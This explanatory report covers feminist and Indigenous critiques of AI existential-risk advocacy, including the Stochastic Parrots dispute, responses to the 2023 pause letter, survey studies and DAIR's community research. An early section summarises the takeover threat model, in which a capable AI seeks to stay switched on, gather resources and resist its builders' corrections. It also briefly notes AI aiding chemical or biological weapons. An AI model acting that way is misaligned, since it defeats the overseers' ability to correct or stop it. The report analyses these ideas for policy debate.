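# Research and governance agendas proposed by feminist and Indigenous critics of AI existential-risk work

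## Who the critics are and what they object to

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Existential-risk work is the research and advocacy that aims to stop artificial intelligence (AI) from causing such an outcome. It has drawn attention from governments and the leaders of the largest AI companies. Its critics, several of whom work in feminist traditions, object to treating extinction, or the loss of human control over machines, as the main problem of AI. They usually propose a harm-centred agenda, which means starting from documented injuries to identifiable people and asking who caused them and who must answer for them. They also point to how Indigenous peoples govern their own data and technology.

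### What existential-risk work claims and proposes

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out two arguments for worry before turning to the critics. One is that AI systems can supply the expert knowledge that people need to kill on a large scale. Researchers once used a system built to design medicines to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than known agents. A language model that explains how to make a pathogen, combined with cheap gene synthesis, could let a small group make a biological weapon.

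The other path involves highly capable AI systems, which match or exceed expert humans over a wide range of tasks and can act with little supervision. People find it hard to state exactly what they want. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. Whatever goal a system ends up with, staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping that goal unchanged will help it achieve the goal. A system that can improve its own abilities may soon surpass the people who built it. When they try to correct its behavior, it has reason to resist, and by then it may plan and persuade better than they do. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and without the machine being conscious or hating anyone.

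Serious people think AI could cause human extinction, but their confidence varies widely. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the odds at 10% to 20%. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) only that they are "not zero".

The argument has led to several kinds of work. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people actually intend. Evaluators test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. Developers set thresholds for those abilities in advance and make "if-then" commitments to add safeguards or stop if a model crosses them. Others want a pause, like the six-month halt in training the most powerful systems that more than 1,000 people called for in an open letter in March 2023 (Goudarzi, 2023). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that companies cannot stop by themselves.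 Fortune (2026) reported that Russell thinks the head of each main AI company would like to "disarm", but that competitors would overtake any company that did so alone and its investors would remove its chief executive.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the nearest thing to an official account of the evidence. Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel. According to ASIS International's summary, the experts treat loss of control as a hypothesis and list it beside false medical advice and faulty code. One supporter of the field, a commentator on the report quoted by AAP, recommended tests, thresholds and if-then commitments but called the world's frameworks for managing such risks "still immature".

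### The Stochastic Parrots paper and the departures from Google

The best-known critics were already in dispute with an AI company before the public warnings of 2023. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's AI ethics team. With Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, and Angelina McMillan-Major, a doctoral student there, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), in which Mitchell is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper asked whether large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words, could be too big. Between 2019 and 2021 the largest had grown from hundreds of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to about 1.6 trillion.

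"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with the environmental harm of training large language models. One training procedure, which included an automated search for the best design, emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That was an extreme case, and training BERT, a widely used Google model, once without such a search took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The paper's objection about who is harmed and who benefits applies in either case. Floods threaten people in the Maldives and Sudan, and nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

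Their second complaint was that a large data set is not necessarily diverse, because some people are not online and others do not feel welcome there, as Bender told UW News in *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021). A model trained on such text picks up the prejudices of those who write most of it. When a data set is too large to document, nobody can trace what went wrong. Bender and colleagues therefore proposed that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

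"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system that strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). It argues that readers mistake the fluent output for a statement that somebody stands behind. As an example of the harm this can cause, it cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.

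Language models have become far more capable since 2021, and the comparison to a parrot in this last argument is now a poor guide to what they can do. The points about cost, undocumented data and missing accountability do not depend on that comparison.

Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper. Jeff Dean, who ran the company's AI research, said the paper "ignored too much relevant research", while Gebru called the review opaque and irregular. Gebru also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, accusing the company of professing support for diversity without acting on it. She left Google in December 2020. She says the company fired her over that email, while Dean told staff that she had offered to resign and the company had accepted. By 4 December, more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed a letter supporting her (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google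 grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*).

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 on different stated grounds, saying that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data off its network. According to Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, she had been using software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. The dispute over the paper therefore led directly to Gebru's departure but only indirectly to Mitchell's.

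Gebru said in Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022) that talk of ethics achieves nothing if institutions do not allow the work to take place. She founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do community-rooted research, in which the people concerned set, or help to set, the questions, methods and uses. Alex Hanna, another former member of the Google team, directs its research. Hanna said in Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* that DAIR starts with people the technology industry has typically excluded, including Black and Indigenous people, people on low incomes and disabled people.

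### The objections

The critics argue that attention and money are limited, and that existential-risk campaigners draw both towards harms that may never happen. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Hanna contrast these "imaginary scenarios" with wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, judge the distraction argument largely unsupported. They note that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that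 interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. This is fair evidence that politicians can attend to both, but weaker evidence about money, because ethics groups that kept their funding might otherwise have received more. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may do little to prevent extinction.

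The critics also suspect that the warnings help AI companies by making their products seem extraordinary. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender remarked that when companies say "AI", they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". This is a weak explanation of why people worry. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and think that the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. They add that tobacco and energy companies have typically played down the dangers of their products. A sales motive also does not explain the concerns of Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

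A related and stronger complaint is that talk of a machine escaping control can hide the responsibility of the people who built it, sold it and connected it to other systems. Bender and Hanna (2026) discussed a panel on extinction hosted by the US senator Bernie Sanders in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, observed that nobody credits nuclear bombs with agency, and that people decide how many to make and when to use them. But Bender granted that one panellist sounded as if he was holding the companies to account, and anyone who demands that named companies stop is plainly doing that.

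Critics also object to who gets to speak. Every member of the Sanders panel was a man, as Hanna pointed out, though two came from China. Gebru's examples go beyond panels. A Moroccan colleague at Google tried to interest people there in how the Moroccan government used social media to harass citizens and journalists, but nothing changed. In Nairobi, subcontracted moderators watched violent footage for Meta for as little as $1.50 an hour, and many suffered mental trauma. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the extinction statement of May 2023 alongside company executives. This answers the charge that executives dominate, but leaves open whether anybody asked a moderator in Nairobi what AI policy should prioritize. Existential-risk researchers could fairly say that extinction would kill the moderators too, but their proposed remedies also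 distribute burdens and powers, and people can reasonably expect to be asked about those.

### Three separate groups

Gebru, Bender and Hanna criticise existential-risk work explicitly and often. Gebru adds an engineering argument to the objections above. A speech recogniser should turn sound into the matching words, so a tester can see when it fails, whereas a chatbot accepts any input and may produce any output. In *Frugal AI*, Gebru (2026) concludes that models without a well-defined task will never be safe, and wants small tools built for stated purposes. Her argument is closer to the existential-risk case than either side tends to admit, since both start from the difficulty of specifying what a general system should do.

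Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein criticise existential-risk work only in passing. Their main subject is data feminism, a set of principles for finding and changing unequal power in data work. They published a book on it in 2020 and extended the principles to AI in 2024. They mention the pause letter because of the skewed gender balance among its signers, and they contrast powerful people who warn of hypothetical harm with researchers who document present harm. Their principles do not depend on these remarks. Like existential-risk researchers, they also want AI systems to be evaluated before they are used.

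The Indigenous traditions mostly began independently of this debate. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, gathers recordings to help revive the Māori language. When an American company asked to license the data, Te Hiku refused, saying that everything it does must serve the Māori people first. Gebru presents Te Hiku as an alternative to giant models, but her use of the example doesn't show what anyone there thinks about extinction.

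Views on AI extinction risk vary among feminists and among Indigenous peoples. A feminist can fear extinction and still ask who wrote the warning, and an Indigenous nation can insist on governing its own data whatever its citizens believe about superintelligence. Political allies also disagree. Maréchal praised Sanders's long advocacy for workers but, in the same conversation, deplored his turn to extinction risk.

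### The work they propose

The critics' proposals, and the traditions they point to, involve a number of distinct tasks:

- Answering a public warning about AI with demands of one's own.
- Running AI research outside the companies, which means finding money, computers and staff that the companies do not control.
- Applying data feminism to an AI project, and building feminist AI in the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.
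- Refusal: declining, alone or collectively, to supply data, take part in research, or build or use a system. Those who refuse state their grounds and usually offer an alternative.
- Governing data under Indigenous authority. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands and knowledge. First Nations in Canada have the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance issued the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019.
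- Designing AI by Indigenous protocol, a community's own rules for how to approach, make, share and care for something.
- Writing law in the United States and the European Union. The EU AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many products. It also requires some users of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a check on people's rights, before first use.
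- Deciding for future generations. Longtermists hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, or in the strong form the first one. Intergenerational responsibility starts elsewhere, from duties that the living hold to ancestors and descendants as members of one continuing community.
- Judging which of these tasks would reduce the danger from highly capable systems, and which set that danger aside on purpose.

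## What critics asked for instead of a pause or an extinction warning

Two public warnings in the spring of 2023 prompted most of the critics' demands. One was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March. Institute staff wrote it after consulting Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI organisations. It called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

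The letter also listed measures for developers and governments to put in place: new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks and provenance records to help tell real media from synthetic, audits and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions to handle economic and political disruption. The Institute's page shows 31,810 signatures.

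Margaret Mitchell objected that nobody could tell which systems counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. But the Institute gave no number, and OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took. A regulator would have had to make the company disclose that figure before enforcing the pause.

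The other warning was the extinction statement, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May. In a single sentence, the signers asked the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, and Goudarzi counted more than 350 other signers. The statement is evidence that such people take the danger seriously, but it contains no proposal that a regulator could carry out.

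### The Stochastic Parrots authors' reply

The first footnote of the pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to support the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. Timnit Gebru was furious, and pointed out in a post that appears in Axbom's *Why that open letter urging an AI development pause is problematic* that the paper had identified claims of human-competitive intelligence as one of the biggest harms of language models. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied that a citation meant only that the cited person was "endorsing that sentence", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. This defence doesn't work, because Gebru rejected that sentence.

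On 31 March, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell responded to the open letter calling for a pause. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the harms that concerned them as the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

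They objected that the pause targeted the wrong systems. Bender wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2023), that the risks "have never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" A halt to models more powerful than GPT-4 would have left GPT-4 and every other product on the market unchanged, and the Institute confirmed in its answers to questions that it did not want to restrict existing systems. The six-month pause would therefore not have helped anyone those systems had injured.

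*Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* (Coldewey, 2023) reproduced the demands in more detail. The critics wanted people to always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media. They wanted the law to require companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures (the models' internal designs). They also wanted companies that build generative systems to be accountable for what those systems produce.

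The demand for disclosure comes closest to something an official could use. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes an index with ten indicators for training data, including its size, composition and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. With a statute behind it, a regulator could turn this list into a form. But the same paper cites Guha and colleagues, who argue that disclosure rules are easy to adopt and may still protect nobody. A published list of data sources does little for a content moderator in Nairobi unless somebody can use it to sue or fine a company.

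The demand for accountability for outputs is not yet specific enough to apply. Legislators would have to decide who may sue, whether the victim must prove negligence, and who pays when a customer has altered the model. The labour demand raises a jurisdiction problem because many of the workers live in one country and work for a subcontractor that serves a company based in another.

The four authors agreed with "a number of recommendations" in the letter, including provenance and watermarking, which they said they had proposed in 2021. The letter's call for liability is also close to their own demand that builders answer for outputs, so the overlap was larger than their tone suggests.

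They objected to the proposals' ties to longtermism. They called the Institute a "longtermist organization" whose vision of the future included space colonies and "trillions of digital people", in a passage that Axbom quoted at length. Their stronger objection was that talk of powerful digital minds "misattributes agency" to machines when responsibility belongs to the people who build them. The philosopher Émile Torres went further in criticizing longtermism, arguing in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that longtermists had hyped human-level AI as a saviour and then panicked when companies tried to build it. This may be a fair history of one movement, but it has little bearing on whether a pause was a good idea.

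### Demands on governments

Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) followed on 3 April. The New York research institute wanted government to pass binding rules that protect people's rights, and it rejected further self-regulation. It suggested starting with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles that the White House issued in 2022, provided that they came with "real enforcement power". The Blueprint had no legal force, so a legislature, but not an agency, could take up this demand.

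Data & Society also complained that the pause letter left the industry to set its own benchmarks. This was partly right, since the companies would have helped write the safety rules that bound them, but the letter gave outside experts a role in writing and auditing those rules and gave governments a fallback role.

In the same month, European lawmakers considering the AI Act received a more specific demand, which they could have written into the bill almost unchanged. *GPAI Policy Brief* (2023) recommends a broad definition of general-purpose AI and suggests basing it on an existing draft. It also argues for duties on the original developer, because businesses that build products on a model cannot repair flaws in the model itself.

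In an August essay in Scientific American, Bender and Alex Hanna urged policymakers to rely on solid research into actual harms, including the intensified policing of Black and Indigenous families, and to distrust papers from corporate laboratories. They objected that OpenAI claimed GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data but would not describe that data, so nobody outside the company could check. The essay's comparison of language models to giant Magic 8 Balls has aged badly, but its complaint about secrecy still holds. Bender and Hanna's advice is about which studies to trust and includes no rules for companies.

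In November 2023, civil society participants at the UK government's AI Safety Summit issued a statement, which twelve organisations and individuals signed and the AI Now Institute published. The signatories asked governments first to enforce existing laws, then to pass new ones that would require independent tests at every stage of development and use, give injured people ways to obtain redress, establish legal liability, and let regulators impose sanctions. They said that companies should not "mark their own homework" and that independent evaluators should get access to data on terms that regulators and researchers set.

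An agency could have started on the first of these immediately, but the others required legislation. The signers also described action on present harms as groundwork for addressing risks that may come later. That may explain why the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, could sign beside the Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded. The AI Now Institute and its co-signers, none of them an Indigenous organisation, admitted that they were "a limited few" and could not speak for everyone whom AI affects.

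A shorter statement from FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, drew more than 250 signatures in 2023. The signers included Gebru, Buolamwini and Lauren Klein, as well as Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy, who work on extinction risk. Agreement across such a broad group left the request vague. The signers asked policymakers to use the tools that research had already produced, but did not choose among them.

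| Who asked | Whom they asked | Main demand | Could a regulator act on it as written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | AI companies, then governments | Six-month pause above GPT-4 | No: no measurable threshold |
| DAIR, March 2023 | Regulators and lawmakers | Disclosure, accountability for outputs, fair labour | Disclosure only, once a law requires it |
| Data & Society, April 2023 | Government | Binding rules based on rights | No: needs legislation |
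| *GPAI Policy Brief*, April 2023 | EU lawmakers | Duties on model developers | Lawmakers could; regulators had to wait for the Act |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Priority for extinction risk | No: no action proposed |
| Bender and Hanna, August 2023 | Policymakers | Reliance on independent research | No: a standard of evidence |
| Summit participants, November 2023 | Governments | Enforcement, independent tests, liability, sanctions | Yes for existing laws |

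### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Most of these replies rest partly on the claim that attention to extinction comes at the expense of people whom AI is hurting now. That claim spread well beyond the critics. In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial telling readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday, and *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks and disinformation, though the committee accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

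Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online survey experiments in 2024. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the studies, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants in the first study rated what AI was capable of causing. The second study instead asked how likely an outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and the third asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

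The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

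One result in the second study favored the critics' view. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.051, against a cutoff of 0.05). The third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its figures imply that a fall of much more than 0.2 points is unlikely among Americans. The third study included no Britons, so it can't show whether the earlier drop came from the British half of the second study's sample.

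Reading five headlines about AI catastrophe did not make people noticeably less concerned about bias or lost jobs, though years of coverage might have a different effect. The critics, however, worried mainly about institutions. A person can rate both kinds of danger as serious, but funders and ministers have to divide limited money and time between them. Testing whether the warnings diverted those resources would require tracking research budgets, parliamentary hearings and regulators' staffing before and after the warnings. The data support little more than Hoes's statement in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

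The UK summit is a small piece of evidence on the other side. The participants thought that fear of the most advanced models had probably motivated it, and the government invited only a few civil society groups, so the warnings may well have influenced who attended. But it seems doubtful that the same ministers would otherwise have held a summit on discrimination or wages.

People who fear extinction also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and don't see their own lives in a story about extinction.

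### Why people signed the pause letter

The critics were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed a longtermist organisation's letter. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. Their paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023), draws on 37 contributions and interviews with 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, but signed because the letter would get attention. He also signed the FAccT statement.

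Several signatories of the pause letter hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, or to push regulators into acting. They shared many of the critics' worries, including misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few firms. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the treatment of outsourced content moderators. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, wanted regulators to be able to inspect data sets and training methods, nearly the same disclosure that "Stochastic Parrots" demanded. Some signatories did fear extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

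Given these interviews, critics cannot assume that signers were indifferent to present harms, and the Institute's supporters cannot assume that the experts who signed feared extinction. The sample was small and came from the earliest signers, with extra emails to people at MIT, so the thousands who signed later may have had other reasons.

### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

No company observed the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter had called for in March 2023. When the six months ended, the Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) appealed to governments, which the critics had been addressing since March. In autumn 2025 the Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Institute lists 134,015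 signatures for the 2025 call, more than four times as many as the pause letter has.

The second condition addresses an objection from 2023 because it gives people outside the companies a say. The demand is still hard to enforce as worded, because a regulator would need a test for superintelligence and a way to measure public consent. The Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is closer to the critics' language, with a warning about "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions".

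Bender and Hanna have responded to the warnings of 2026 much as they did to earlier ones. On their podcast, they treated Bernie Sanders's panel on extinction as another distraction. Gebru argued in *Frugal AI* that models without a well-defined task can never be safe. A legislator who agreed with her would have to restrict general-purpose systems already on sale, which the ban on superintelligence would not affect.

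## Running AI research outside the companies

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna urged policymakers to distrust papers from corporate laboratories, but research done elsewhere needs researchers and funding. Timnit Gebru had already begun to address this problem in December 2021, when she launched DAIR exactly a year after her departure from Google. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) describes the aim as a place where researchers across the globe can set the agenda and work from their own communities. DAIR started as a project of the nonprofit Code for Science and Society, according to SiliconANGLE (2021). Its staff now work in North America, Europe and Africa.

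Google's managers could ask Gebru to withdraw a paper. Nobody at a technology company can do that to a researcher at DAIR. Independence still leaves open questions such as who chooses the topics and who owns the results.

### Who sets the questions

DAIR has published its research philosophy as a small illustrated booklet, *Towards truly community-centered research*. It has seven headings, including community, redistribution and accountability, with a list of questions under each. Researchers are to ask themselves whether community collaborators get the same money, acknowledgement and respect from a project as they do, and whether a collaboration could hurt the people who joined it. Because DAIR calls these questions and not rules, outsiders would find it hard to show that it had failed to follow them.

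Raesetje Sefala, a research fellow at DAIR, studied how apartheid-era segregation persists in South African cities. Tech Brew (2021) reported that her analysis of aerial images suggested that most vacant land in a region where many poor people live became wealthy housing between 2011 and 2017. Much of the work was building the set of labelled images, and Gebru told Communications of the ACM that such research is very difficult to publish in computer science. A junior academic who needs publications would have good reason to avoid it. DAIR can fund it anyway because it treats a paper as a means of improving something for a particular group of people.

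### The harm audit

Gebru's best-known earlier research used an older method, the harm audit, in which outsiders test a commercial system on different groups of people and publish the results. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published *Gender Shades*, which tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female.

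The usual test sets were unsuitable because lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of the faces in one and 86% in another. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by gender and by a six-point dermatological scale of skin type, then compared error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

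Overall, all three products were right between 88% and 94% of the time. None was wrong more than 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women Microsoft's product was wrong 20.8% of the time, Face++ 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a second test in 2019. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. At Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, it was about 31% and 23%. The contrast is decent evidence that naming a company makes it fix the fault. In June 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product. The Washington Post credited Gebru's research with prompting Amazon and others to change their practices, but these announcements came within weeks of the murder of George Floyd, and the protests probably mattered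 at least as much. The 2018 error rates are out of date and do not describe today's products.

An audit like this can show that a product works badly for some people, but the obvious remedy, making it work equally well for everyone, doesn't prevent harmful uses. Hanna pointed out to Communications of the ACM that people might agree to have their data train an algorithm that recognises darker-skinned women, and others could still use that algorithm in racist or sexist ways. By the time DAIR opened, Gebru's own focus had shifted to who builds AI, who benefits and who gets to decide, as TIME reported. Those questions call for a different method from measuring error rates.

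### Workers' Inquiry, step by step

Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist at DAIR and the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, spent years interviewing data workers, who label training data and moderate content. They included young people in the slums of Buenos Aires and Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who labelled satellite images for drones.

In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli recalls that the papers won awards while the workers' conditions stayed the same. In 2023 she started the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which the workers do the research themselves.

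*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method called Workers' Inquiry as a Research Methodology. It updates an approach from 1880, when Karl Marx sent French workers a list of 100 questions about their jobs because he believed only they could fully describe their conditions. The method has four steps, which overlap in practice.

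Miceli's team recruited through contacts from earlier fieldwork. Candidates had to be data workers who were involved in some way in organising their colleagues. The team interviewed them, went through the risks, and offered to read the contracts and consent forms with them in a language they knew. Each recruit agreed to work 50 to 70 hours over two to three months for €35 an hour, which was the entry-level wage for a researcher at a German university and the most the team could afford. That comes to €1,750 to €2,450 per person, or roughly €44,000 to €61,000 for all 25.

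In the second step the workers choose their questions and learn how to answer them. They attend group sessions on research methods and data management, and each has an adviser from the team who shares a language with them. They then interview or survey their co-workers. Every worker controls a budget for paying interviewees, illustrators and translators.

Next they analyse the material and choose a format, which can be a report but has more often been something like a podcast, comic or film. Most of the protection also happens at this stage. The team distorts voices, blurs images and replaces names for anyone who wants anonymity, and a lawyer in the worker's country checks each piece before it is published.

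The last step is publication and any organising that follows. The workers keep authorship and ownership of their pieces, which appear on the project's website under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. Many of the workers have signed non-disclosure agreements and find interviews painful, so the team wants journalists to be able to quote the work without contacting its author. The licence also lets an AI company reuse a worker's comic, whereas Te Hiku Media has refused to license its recordings.

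### Three inquiries

Between 2023 and 2025 the 25 workers, from ten countries, produced 21 pieces. Miceli and colleagues describe how three of them came about.

Three workers in Germany moderated Facebook and Instagram posts for Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcing company. They adapted Marx's questionnaire, adding questions on work-life balance, and used it to interview colleagues for a podcast. They decided to name Telus and Meta despite strict non-disclosure agreements. They used pseudonyms and distorted their voices, and they spoke German because their accents in English might have given them away. They belonged to ver.di, a large German union, which gave them no legal protection, and they said so in the podcast. Their demands became a letter that Miceli read at a European Parliament hearing.

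Botlhokwa Ranta had moderated content for Meta in Nairobi through the outsourcing company Sama. She joined with three co-workers, but the group fell out and split up. Ranta interviewed migrant women about sexual violence and their dependence on work visas, and made a zine, a small self-published magazine. She had never done anything like it, and she struggled to turn the transcripts into a story. Going back over the accounts also retraumatised her, and the team brought in a therapist, later than Miceli now thinks it should have. Ranta also learned that dismissed migrant workers were stranded in Nairobi with debts and expiring visas. The team and its allies raised money, and 11 women got home.

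Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan in Colombia, works for several online platforms while coping with a chronic illness and caring for others. She was the only formal recruit from a network of Latin American workers, whom she consulted over Facebook and WhatsApp. She made an animated film under her own name but did not name the platforms, as her peers wished. She later testified at the European Parliament.

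These cases are good evidence that the abuses happen, and they include details that an outside interviewer would probably have missed. They can't show how common the abuses are, because the sample is only 25 people and the team selected them for being organisers, who may have worse employers than average or notice more abuse. Estimating the share of moderators who suffer trauma would require a random sample from company payrolls, which the companies are unlikely to release.

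Miceli and colleagues also acknowledge that every edit that made a piece clearer risked replacing the worker's voice with their own. They add that universities and funders did not always count a podcast as research, and that some asked what the academics had contributed if the workers were the authors.

The hardest case was a worker who supported free-market policies and criticised socialism within a Marxist project. Miceli and colleagues ask whether the method should make room for such views but leave the question open. The method also has no step for handling findings that suit the employer. So far, its designers are also the people judging how well it works.

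### What followed

In Kenya, a group of data workers decided to form a Data Labelers Association and asked Miceli's team for support. The team helped organise the launch event and recruited other organisations to back it, so the Inquiry was an ally of the association, not its founder. The same is broadly true in Germany. Miceli recalls supporting the Telus moderators when they founded a workers' council, but according to the 2025 paper the council already existed when they joined. She says the project could not fundamentally change the material conditions of most data workers.

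A bigger opportunity came in June 2026, when the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards, voted on its first convention about platform work. Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, had reviewed the draft and recommended five changes:

- Name mental health explicitly in the safety rules.
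- Limit non-disclosure agreements that stop workers from talking about their work or organising.
- Count training, waiting and preparation as paid time.
- Widen human review of rejected tasks, including who owns partly finished work.
- Give workers a record of their skills and history that they can take from one platform to another.

The ILO adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch called it a major step for millions of workers in *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The convention covers online as well as local work and includes the self-employed (De Stefano, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, 2026). Workers may leave a situation that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. De Stefano, a labour lawyer who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations,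 thinks this should protect people who have to look at harmful content.

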